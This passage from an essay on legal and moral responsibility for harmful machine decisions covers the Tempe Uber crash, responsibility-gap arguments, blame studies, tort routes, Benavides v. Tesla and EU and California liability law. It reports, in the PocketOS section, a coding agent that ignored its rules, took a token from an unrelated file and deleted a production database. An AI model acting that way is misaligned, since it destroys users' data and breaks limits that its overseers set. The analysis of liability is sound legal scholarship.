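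Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" describes who gets blamed, but not how much of that blame the operator deserved. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island did contribute to the accident. Someone still has to check what control the operator had, or the term could be used to excuse anyone who worked with a computer.

### The prosecution after Tempe

Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a one-page letter, without giving reasons (Polk, 2019). She also thought that the collision video probably misrepresented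 the event, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, and the case went back to Maricopa County.

Prosecutors there charged the supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

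The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was bound to happen eventually. The two sides also disagreed about which phone she had been looking at. The defence said that the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a company messaging program on a work phone on her knee. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking towards her personal phone, at the bottom of the centre console. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide between these accounts. The difference matters because a supervisor distracted by her employer's messages would have a much better case for sharing the blame.

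"One job" was not quite accurate either, because Vasquez also had to note unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. A second employee had done this until Uber cut the crew to one. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that a fair role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The role Uber gave its supervisors failed the last criterion and arguably the third. But the tablet's records indicate that Vasquez was not using it just before the crash.

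She would have had executive control in the seconds that mattered if she had been watching. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half hour, and her phone had been streaming since the start of the trip. It would be wrong to call her simply a moral crumple zone, because some of the blame was fair.

The outcome is still lopsided because Vasquez was the only defendant. Uber's managers and engineers decided on staffing, oversight and emergency braking over months, with far more information than she had and the authority to choose differently. After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. Polk may have been right about the law, since a corporation's criminal liability is difficult to prove, but her decision did not settle Uber's moral responsibility or civil liability.

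### Finding nobody responsible

The opposite mistake is to conclude that because the machine made the decision, no person answers for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In outline:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's action only if that person knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
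2. A machine that learns acts on rules that its makers did not write, and these rules may change while it is in use.
3. So for some of its actions, neither the makers nor the operators could have foreseen or prevented what it did.
4. The machine is not a moral agent and cannot be responsible itself.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly take the blame for those actions.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered, and considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned the army that the weapon could make such errors. The officer ordered the mission but did not control the weapon's choice of target. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow takes from the ethics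 of war the premise that an army may kill only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Most critics dispute the first premise. A company is responsible for a particular error it did not foresee if it could foresee errors of that kind and released the machine anyway. The maker of a detector that finds 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians knows that the detector will miss some, though not which ones. Uber's software at Tempe is an even easier case, because the company had already foreseen pedestrians like Herzberg.

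Defenders of the gap can reply that this is too weak a basis for blame. Every car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but that knowledge alone does not make each death its fault. If the company searched carefully for dangerous situations and reduced the risk to a level that society accepts, it did nothing wrong when its system met a danger that no reasonable search would have found. Sparrow makes a related point about commanders. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts responsibility for shells that go astray, but the more freely a weapon chooses its own targets, the less its choices reflect the officer's orders. A critic can answer that deploying such an unpredictable weapon is reckless, so the officer is at fault and there is no gap. This answer is persuasive for poorly tested weapons, but less so for a machine with a long and excellent record.

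Another reply is to hold the organisation responsible. Dozens of engineers and managers may each have contributed too little to be blamed individually, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, but the company that employed them can still be responsible as a whole. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as both legal persons and moral agents, and rule out the AI system itself because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They also assume, however, that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. If so, the responsibility gap may remain, because it is unclear why the company would be to blame if no member did anything blameworthy. This difficulty does not arise if a company can be at fault for how it divides up work even when every employee did their part properly.

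Much of the dispute depends on what "responsible" means. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Porter and colleagues distinguish causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being liable to a legal penalty, and being morally responsible. The gap argument is about moral responsibility. Even if it succeeds, somebody still had a duty to test the machine, and a legislature can make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was to blame.

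So the responsibility gap is probably real but narrow, covering harm from machines that people tested carefully, deployed sensibly and supervised as well as they could. None of the accidents in Warsaw, Tempe or San Francisco clearly fits that description. The gap may matter more for its effect on public opinion. John Danaher has argued that people who want to see someone punished will be frustrated when no one deserves it, and may then punish the wrong person. Elish similarly expects operators to absorb responsibility in such gaps.

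### Whom people blame when both drivers err

Psychologists have tested whether people shift blame towards the human. In the largest set of experiments, reported by Awad, Levine and colleagues in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, participants in the United States read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories only the second driver erred, by overriding a main driver who was on a safe course and swerving into the pedestrian. In others both erred, the main driver by failing to avoid the pedestrian and the second by failing to step in. Participants then rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and, in the first three studies, for causing the death.

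When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the human more.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Material | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories about four kinds of two-driver car | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories about cars shared by a human and a machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
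| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same articles, shown to a nationally representative sample | 2.6 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the average rating for each condition and helps to explain the difference. In the first study, a human supervisor who failed to correct a machine scored 73, almost the same as one who failed to correct another human (74). But the rating of a machine as main driver fell from 68 with a machine supervisor to 57 with a human one. Having a human present mainly reduced the blame on the machine, rather than increasing the blame on the human. The drop was larger in the second study, from 76 for a machine driving alone to 60 with a human supervisor and 49 when the machine was the supervisor.

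Studies 4 and 5 used the same articles, but the difference fell from 10.7 points among paid online volunteers to 2.6 in the representative sample (last row of the table), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.3. With 2,000 participants, this result is statistically reliable but small. Awad and colleagues note that the human got more blame in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, but the subgroups overlap, so these are not independent confirmations. The third study's result is also fragile, because the 2018 version, which used more participants and a slightly different statistical model, reported no effect there.

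In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame a supervisor less when the supervisor is less able to respond. They divided 250 participants among five versions of a story in which a car had driven itself for a long time, suddenly asked the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to do so. The driver was attentive, distracted for a few seconds or distracted for longer. Distracted drivers had either chosen to use the car's entertainment system or were daydreaming.

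Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower than attentive ones for awareness of the situation, and rated drivers with less awareness as less able to take control. Yet they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible. They rated the car about 65 points lower than the driver for responsibility, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. Participants did not assign more blame to the car or the manufacturer as the driver became less able to intervene.

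Other researchers have found that people judge machines more harshly. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, a study of 198 participants, people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers who made the same mistake. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reviews earlier results that point in both directions. Some of the conflict disappears when machines that drive alone are considered separately from those that share control with a person. People blame a machine driving alone about as much as a human driving alone, or more, but they blame the machine less than the human when the two share control. In the second of Awad's studies, even the occupant of a fully automated car, who had no part in the driving, received a blame score of about 33 when the car failed to avoid the pedestrian. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution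 Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites similar research, in which people held occupants responsible partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

### Juries and desert

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be biased towards absolving the manufacturer when both human and machine have erred. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when car makers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries because people blamed the driver. They recommend national safety rules for shared-control cars so that standards do not depend on jury verdicts.

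Their experiments are reasonable evidence that jurors may start out leaning that way, but weak evidence about verdicts. A good lawyer could easily overcome a difference of 2.6 points. Jurors hear expert witnesses, receive legal instructions and argue with each other, whereas the participants read a short story alone. A juror in a civil case may also have to divide fault into percentages or decide whether a design was defective, and neither is the same as rating blame from 0 to 100. The finding that matters most to a manufacturer is how much having a human in the car reduces its blame. The data from the representative sample can't show this, because none of its stories involved a machine driving alone. The drops of 11 to 27 points all come from online volunteers.

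These ratings record opinions, which can be unfair even when most people share them, so they don't establish who deserves the blame. Beckers and colleagues compare their results with other researchers' principle that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome. By that standard, the participants in their study blamed the drivers too much.

The principle needs a qualification, because people can be responsible for making themselves unable to act. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame them for deciding to drive. The same reasoning can justify blaming a supervisor who chose to read the news while the car drove. It doesn't apply to a supervisor whose mind wandered after a long, uneventful drive, yet Beckers's participants blamed both supervisors about equally.

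## Deciding liability in court

Someone who wants compensation for a machine's bad decision has to choose a legal route and prove everything it requires. The requirements differ between routes, and a claimant can follow several at once. The table simplifies the four main routes, because the details vary between countries and between US states.

| Route | Whom the claimant sues | What the claimant has to prove | Main difficulty when nothing broke |
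|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The user, the deployer (whoever puts the system to work) or the developer | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused the harm | Finding the human choice that was careless |
| Design defect | The manufacturer | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm | Showing that a better design was possible |
| Vicarious liability | An employer | An employee did something wrongful in the course of the job | A machine is not an employee |
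| Strict liability | Whoever carries on the activity | The activity caused the harm | Courts apply it to few activities |

A manufacturing defect claim is almost useless when a system decides badly without malfunctioning, because the claim requires that the unit departed from its design, and such a system has not.

Foreseeability is an obstacle on most of these routes. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, finds it in negligence, product liability and strict liability, and notes that AI companies often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, which weakens that argument. The maker of a driverless car, for example, can hardly call a collision with a pedestrian unforeseeable. The argument is stronger when a software agent does something that nobody has seen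 one do before, but jurors may still reject it. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that juries may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

### Negligence and the cost of a fix

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that a particular person or company was careless. A user may have looked away, a deployer may have reduced the crew, or a developer may have left out a safety check. A claimant could have alleged all three after the Tempe crash, where Uber was both deployer and developer. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no civil court examined the software.

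According to the legal publication Lawfare, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they generally treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence. A car maker that never carried out the search for triggering conditions that ISO 21448 calls for would therefore have difficulty showing that it took reasonable care, even though the standard is voluntary.

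The best-known attempt to make "reasonable care" precise comes from the US judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose that driving software makes a particular wrong decision once in 10 million trips, that each such error does $5 million of harm, and that a fix would cost $4 million. (These numbers are invented.) A fleet makes 20 million trips a year, and one human driver with the same error rate makes 1,000. The expected harm in a year is

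fleet: 20,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 × $5,000,000 = $10,000,000

driver: 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 × $5,000,000 = $500

The fleet's owner is negligent if it does not spend the $4 million, but nobody would expect the driver to spend that much to prevent $500 of harm. The driver is just as dangerous on any one trip, since every trip carries 50 cents of expected harm whoever makes it. The law requires more of the fleet's owner because its cars run identical software, which lets one error spread through the fleet but also lets the company pay for a fix once and copy it to every car.

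The break-even point is 8 million trips a year. A start-up that makes 2 million trips a year causes $1 million of expected harm annually and would seem to avoid liability, although its passengers face the same risk as other companies' passengers. A court could respond that the fix lasts longer than a year. Over five years, it would prevent $5 million of harm even for the start-up, which is more than the fix costs.

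Side effects can reverse the result. If the fix made the cars brake needlessly, and this caused one $100,000 collision per 250,000 trips, the fleet would have 80 such collisions a year, costing $8 million. The net benefit would fall to $2 million, and leaving the fix out would be reasonable. Uber made a similar argument to defend its one-second wait. A company that did this calculation beforehand, with real data on false alarms, has a much better defence than one that raises the point after a death.

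In practice, jurors usually hear an instruction about reasonable care and never see the formula. The formula also requires a value for P, which nobody has for a scenario that no engineer has thought of. In those cases, the useful question is how hard the company searched for such scenarios.

### Proving that the design was defective

A design defect claim concerns the product, not the company's conduct. US courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect", according to a Florida judgment quoted in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving out that design made the product not reasonably safe. Florida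 courts use both tests. Nevada has long relied on consumer expectations, according to CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a law school text, while the Third Restatement, an influential summary of US law, proposed the risk-utility test in 1998.

Judges are reluctant to apply the consumer-expectations test to complicated products, even though it seems well suited to strange errors. Nobody needs to read source code to know that a taxi should not drag a pedestrian along the road. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the California Court of Appeal ruled against a Tesla owner who had relied only on this test. In 2018 Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in her four-day-old Model X, and her two-year-old son climbed in and started the car, which hit her. The trial judge ended the case once she had presented her evidence, and she appealed. According to a summary by Notice Registry, ordinary consumers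 lack the everyday experience to form safety expectations about a toddler's misuse of such systems, and Harcourt had given up the alternative test, which might have worked.

The risk-utility test avoids that problem but puts a greater burden on the claimant. In a claim over the Tempe crash, an expert could have proposed an obvious alternative design: keeping a pedestrian's earlier positions when the software changed her label. The claimant would have needed access to the software to prove that this would have helped. Uber's later version would have been hard to use as evidence, because US courts generally do not let claimants use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective. Courts may allow such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was feasible if the company disputes that.

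An alternative design is harder to specify when the system's behaviour is learned. A claimant could propose training it on more pictures of people with bicycles, but only retraining and testing the system would show whether that would have changed the decision, and the company holds the data. It is probably easier to argue that the maker should have put a conventional check around the learned part, since an expert can show exactly when a few lines of ordinary code would have been triggered.

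### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented verdict on these questions concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on, a level 2 system that he had to supervise. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

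The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) reports that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and never braked. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking, and the claimants' expert never firmly concluded that it should have activated. It is therefore uncertain how far the failure to brake was the machine's bad decision and how far it resulted from McGee's override.

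McGee had executive control. He could have braked at any time, and he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. He also accepted that watching the road was his job, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for an obstacle. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom relied on that testimony when she let the case go to trial, and that she held that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible. She dismissed the claims for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, leaving those for defective design and failure to warn.

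The evidence against Tesla concerned choices it made long before that evening. Its manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed drivers to use it on ordinary two-lane roads like this one. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* lists this as one of two design theories that Bloom thought a reasonable jury could accept. Tesla had also recorded McGee's inattention, for which Autopilot locked him out 23 times in the three months he owned the car. He often parked, shifted back into drive and switched Autopilot on again.

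In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, but jurors could still assign fault to him. They put the compensatory damages at $129 million, according to Hoodline (2026), so Tesla's share was

$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $42.6 million

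Insurance Journal (2026) reported the split as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek (2026). If the cap is based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the total falls to about $170 million. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending after the Chamber filed its brief there in July.

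The Chamber's brief is the best statement of the case for manufacturers. According to the brief, the claimants wanted three features: software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera that watched the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that in 2019 none of these was standard in the industry, no ordinary consumer expected them, and the braking feature would have caused false alarms. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The Chamber adds that a manufacturer should not have to insure the public against reckless drivers, and that holding a company liable for offering one safety feature without others will discourage companies from offering any.

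The point about false alarms is fair. The state-of-the-art argument is weaker for the other two features, because General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Two of the three alternatives were therefore feasible, whatever consumers expected. Causation was a harder problem for the claimants. Their own experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. The claimants answered that Autopilot had made him complacent, which fits the research on supervisors but is difficult to prove in his particular case.

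The verdict is limited evidence about machines' bad decisions in general. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows which defect persuaded this one, and a judgment about a supervised car doesn't settle how a court would treat a car with no driver. The law could also change. According to Electrek, a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026 but could return.

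### Answering for a machine as for an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. This would have been the simplest way to hold Uber liable after the Tempe crash, because Rafaela Vasquez worked for the company and was not watching the road. The claimant would not have had to discuss tracking histories or braking limits. If the car had been empty, there would have been no employee whose negligence the claimant could rely on.

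Some writers would treat the machine as an employee. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. If a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes, he argues, it should not escape liability by replacing the writer with software. Schneier cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

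The Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot as for anything else on its website, and the German court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business, so neither decision depends on treating software as an employee. These cases are also easier to decide than a crash case, because a false statement is wrong whoever wrote it, while a collision is wrongful only if someone drove badly. To judge an empty car, a court needs a standard for the car's driving.

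A US court has also used agency law in a discrimination case against Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). That made Workday a possible defendant alongside the employers.

### A reasonable-person standard for machines

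The missing standard could be the one courts apply to people, as Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, proposed in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Once a supplier has shown that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts would judge its accidents by negligence, looking at what the machine did rather than how engineers designed it. The supplier would pay if a reasonable person would have done better. Abbott's main reason is that holding automation to strict liability, while people pay only for carelessness, discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. He expects that courts will eventually judge human drivers against a reasonable computer.

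*Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), by law professor William Widen and automated-vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman, proposes a similar standard. The law would recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be responsible for any breach. Widen and Koopman are concerned about the cost to victims, since a person with a broken leg can afford to prove that a car ran a red light but not to hire experts to find the reason in the software.

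Under this standard, a jury deciding the Cruise crash in San Francisco would consider only what a careful driver would have done. It might well excuse the first impact but would almost certainly find the company liable for the decision to pull over. No one would have to explain why the software made that decision.

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the law professor Mark Geistfeld argues that courts should look at the fleet's overall performance, because one system drives every vehicle in it. A manufacturer would meet its duty to provide reasonably safe driving if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, and if it warned people about the remaining risk. That would give companies much more certainty, but it would let Cruise use a good average to defend a decision that no competent driver would make. Under Widen and Koopman's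 approach, by contrast, jurors see one crash and none of the crashes the fleet avoided. A machine could also escape liability for an accident that a better design would easily have prevented, simply because no human could have prevented it.

A more basic objection is that a machine cannot be careless. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, had described in 1996. One is the habit of blaming computers as if they were moral actors, which hides the people who should be held accountable. The "computer driver" could encourage that habit. But under both proposals the company pays, so the fiction prevents it from escaping liability. The remaining danger is that a jury could judge the machine's conduct without ever learning about the managers' decisions behind it.

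The standard also works best where people already do the same job. Traffic courts have a century of experience deciding what a careful driver would do, but there is much less agreement about what a reasonable person would do in the position of a software agent that can search a company's files and issue commands in seconds.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder and the firm that hosted the data have both published accounts of the incident.

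*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is founder Crane's account of the incident. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters.

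The agent had instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it had broken its rules. An agent's explanation of its own behavior can be wrong, but this one fits the sequence of events.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the command as it would for any other program. Nothing had broken, and by the definitions used for vehicles this was a bad decision. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the route the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. It also recovered the data from separate disaster backups, so Crane's early account overstates the permanent loss. Crane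 writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

At least four companies contributed. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent and advertised guardrails against destructive actions, Railway accepted an irreversible command without confirmation, and PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Under Hand's test, the case against Railway looks strong, because asking for confirmation would have cost little and Railway already did so on its own website. A claimant could also easily propose an alternative design. Railway could reply that PocketOS chose the token and the agent, and a jury might divide the fault, as the Florida jury did.

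PocketOS would still have trouble winning a tort claim, such as one for negligence or product liability. US courts generally leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law, and some doubt that software is a product. Contracts for online services usually limit the supplier's liability, which Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability" in 1996. PYMNTS reports a law firm's view that such limits do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a company that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled.

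### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that he sees such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. He argued that if a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that audit trails show what really happened. Days later, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the agency would investigate AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

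Ferguson is right that someone chose the model, wrote the instructions and supplied the access. But nobody at PocketOS told the tool to delete the database, and the tool's written rules forbade it. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access it had been given. On that view, a court should examine the decisions that gave the agent so much access. Calling the agent a tool rules out blaming it but does not settle which of the four companies should pay.

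Brinsa also points out that no statute or court ruling supports the chairman's remarks. The chairman's record suggests a narrower position than his remarks do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, on the grounds that a tool's capacity for misuse did not make its maker liable. The FTC enforces consumer protection law on the public's behalf, and its statute does not let an injured person sue.

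Laws that require intent are harder to apply to agents. The main US hacking statute covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. The intent requirement causes little difficulty when a company designs an agent to enter particular accounts. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, although the users had. But if an agent breaks into a system that nobody sent it to, there may be no person with the necessary intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law".

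### When reasonable care is not enough

Even when courts apply negligence law correctly, some victims receive no compensation because nobody failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care by companies and users cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties.

Suppose the company in the earlier example makes the $4 million fix to its fleet, the fix prevents 80% of the errors, and no further improvement is worth its cost. The expected harm falls from $10 million a year to $2 million. The company has done all the law requires, so it is not negligent and does not compensate the person who suffers $5 million of harm about once every two and a half years. Under strict liability, where a defendant pays even if it took all due care, the company would pay that $2 million a year, or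 10 cents a trip.

Strict liability would change who bears the remaining loss but not which fix this company buys, since the $4 million is worth spending under either rule. It could also encourage precautions that no claimant could have identified and raised in court, because the company would profit from any improvement that cost less than the harm it prevented.

Courts traditionally reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A driverless car that crashes less often than a human driver hardly fits that category, so legislators would probably have to extend the rule. *Just Strict Liability*, in the *Cardozo Law Review*, makes a moral argument for doing so. It holds that people owe each other care that only a person can give, so someone who hands that task to a machine should pay for the harm it does, even if handing it over was reasonable. This explains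 why a victim might feel wronged by an excellent machine, but the argument seems too broad, because it is odd to call the switch to a machine a failure of care towards people if the machine injures far fewer of them.

Abbott's worry that strict liability would discourage safer machines is more practical. At 10 cents a trip, it would be unlikely to stop anyone, but the cost could be much higher for a system that errs often or whose harm has no obvious limit, such as an agent with access to thousands of companies' data. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would replace lawsuits in some fields with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, which pays fixed benefits without proof of fault. He would keep ordinary legal rules for financial and legal advice. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also argue that no single rule will suit every use. That seems right,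 because the harms differ as much as a car crash and a deleted database.

### Current and proposed laws

The European Union has gone furthest towards liability without fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

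A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates under their control.

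The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This would help someone harmed by a learned system whose decision nobody can explain. But liability still requires a defect, and courts have yet to decide what level of safety people are entitled to expect from a car that is much safer than a human driver but occasionally does something bizarre. A manufacturer may also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence.

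The two main cases would have different outcomes under these rules. If a defect in the car contributed to a crash like the one in Key Largo, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. In the actual case, Tesla owes only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. The directive does not provide for punitive damages. PocketOS would get nothing, because only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they do not use it professionally.

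In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped claimants who had to prove fault, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims against the users and deployers of AI systems.

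California has made a narrower change. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument would fail in a California court. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. Railway, for example, could not argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it could blame PocketOS for storing the token. The claimant must still establish liability on one of the ordinary grounds.

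At the federal level there are only proposals. Stanciuc describes a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that is still based on negligence: a developer would have to pay if it had not taken reasonable steps to restrict its models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A rule like Trahan's could cover cases where an agent breaks into a system without being told to, in which it is hard to identify a defendant under a law based on intent.

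## Laws that settle in advance who answers for the system

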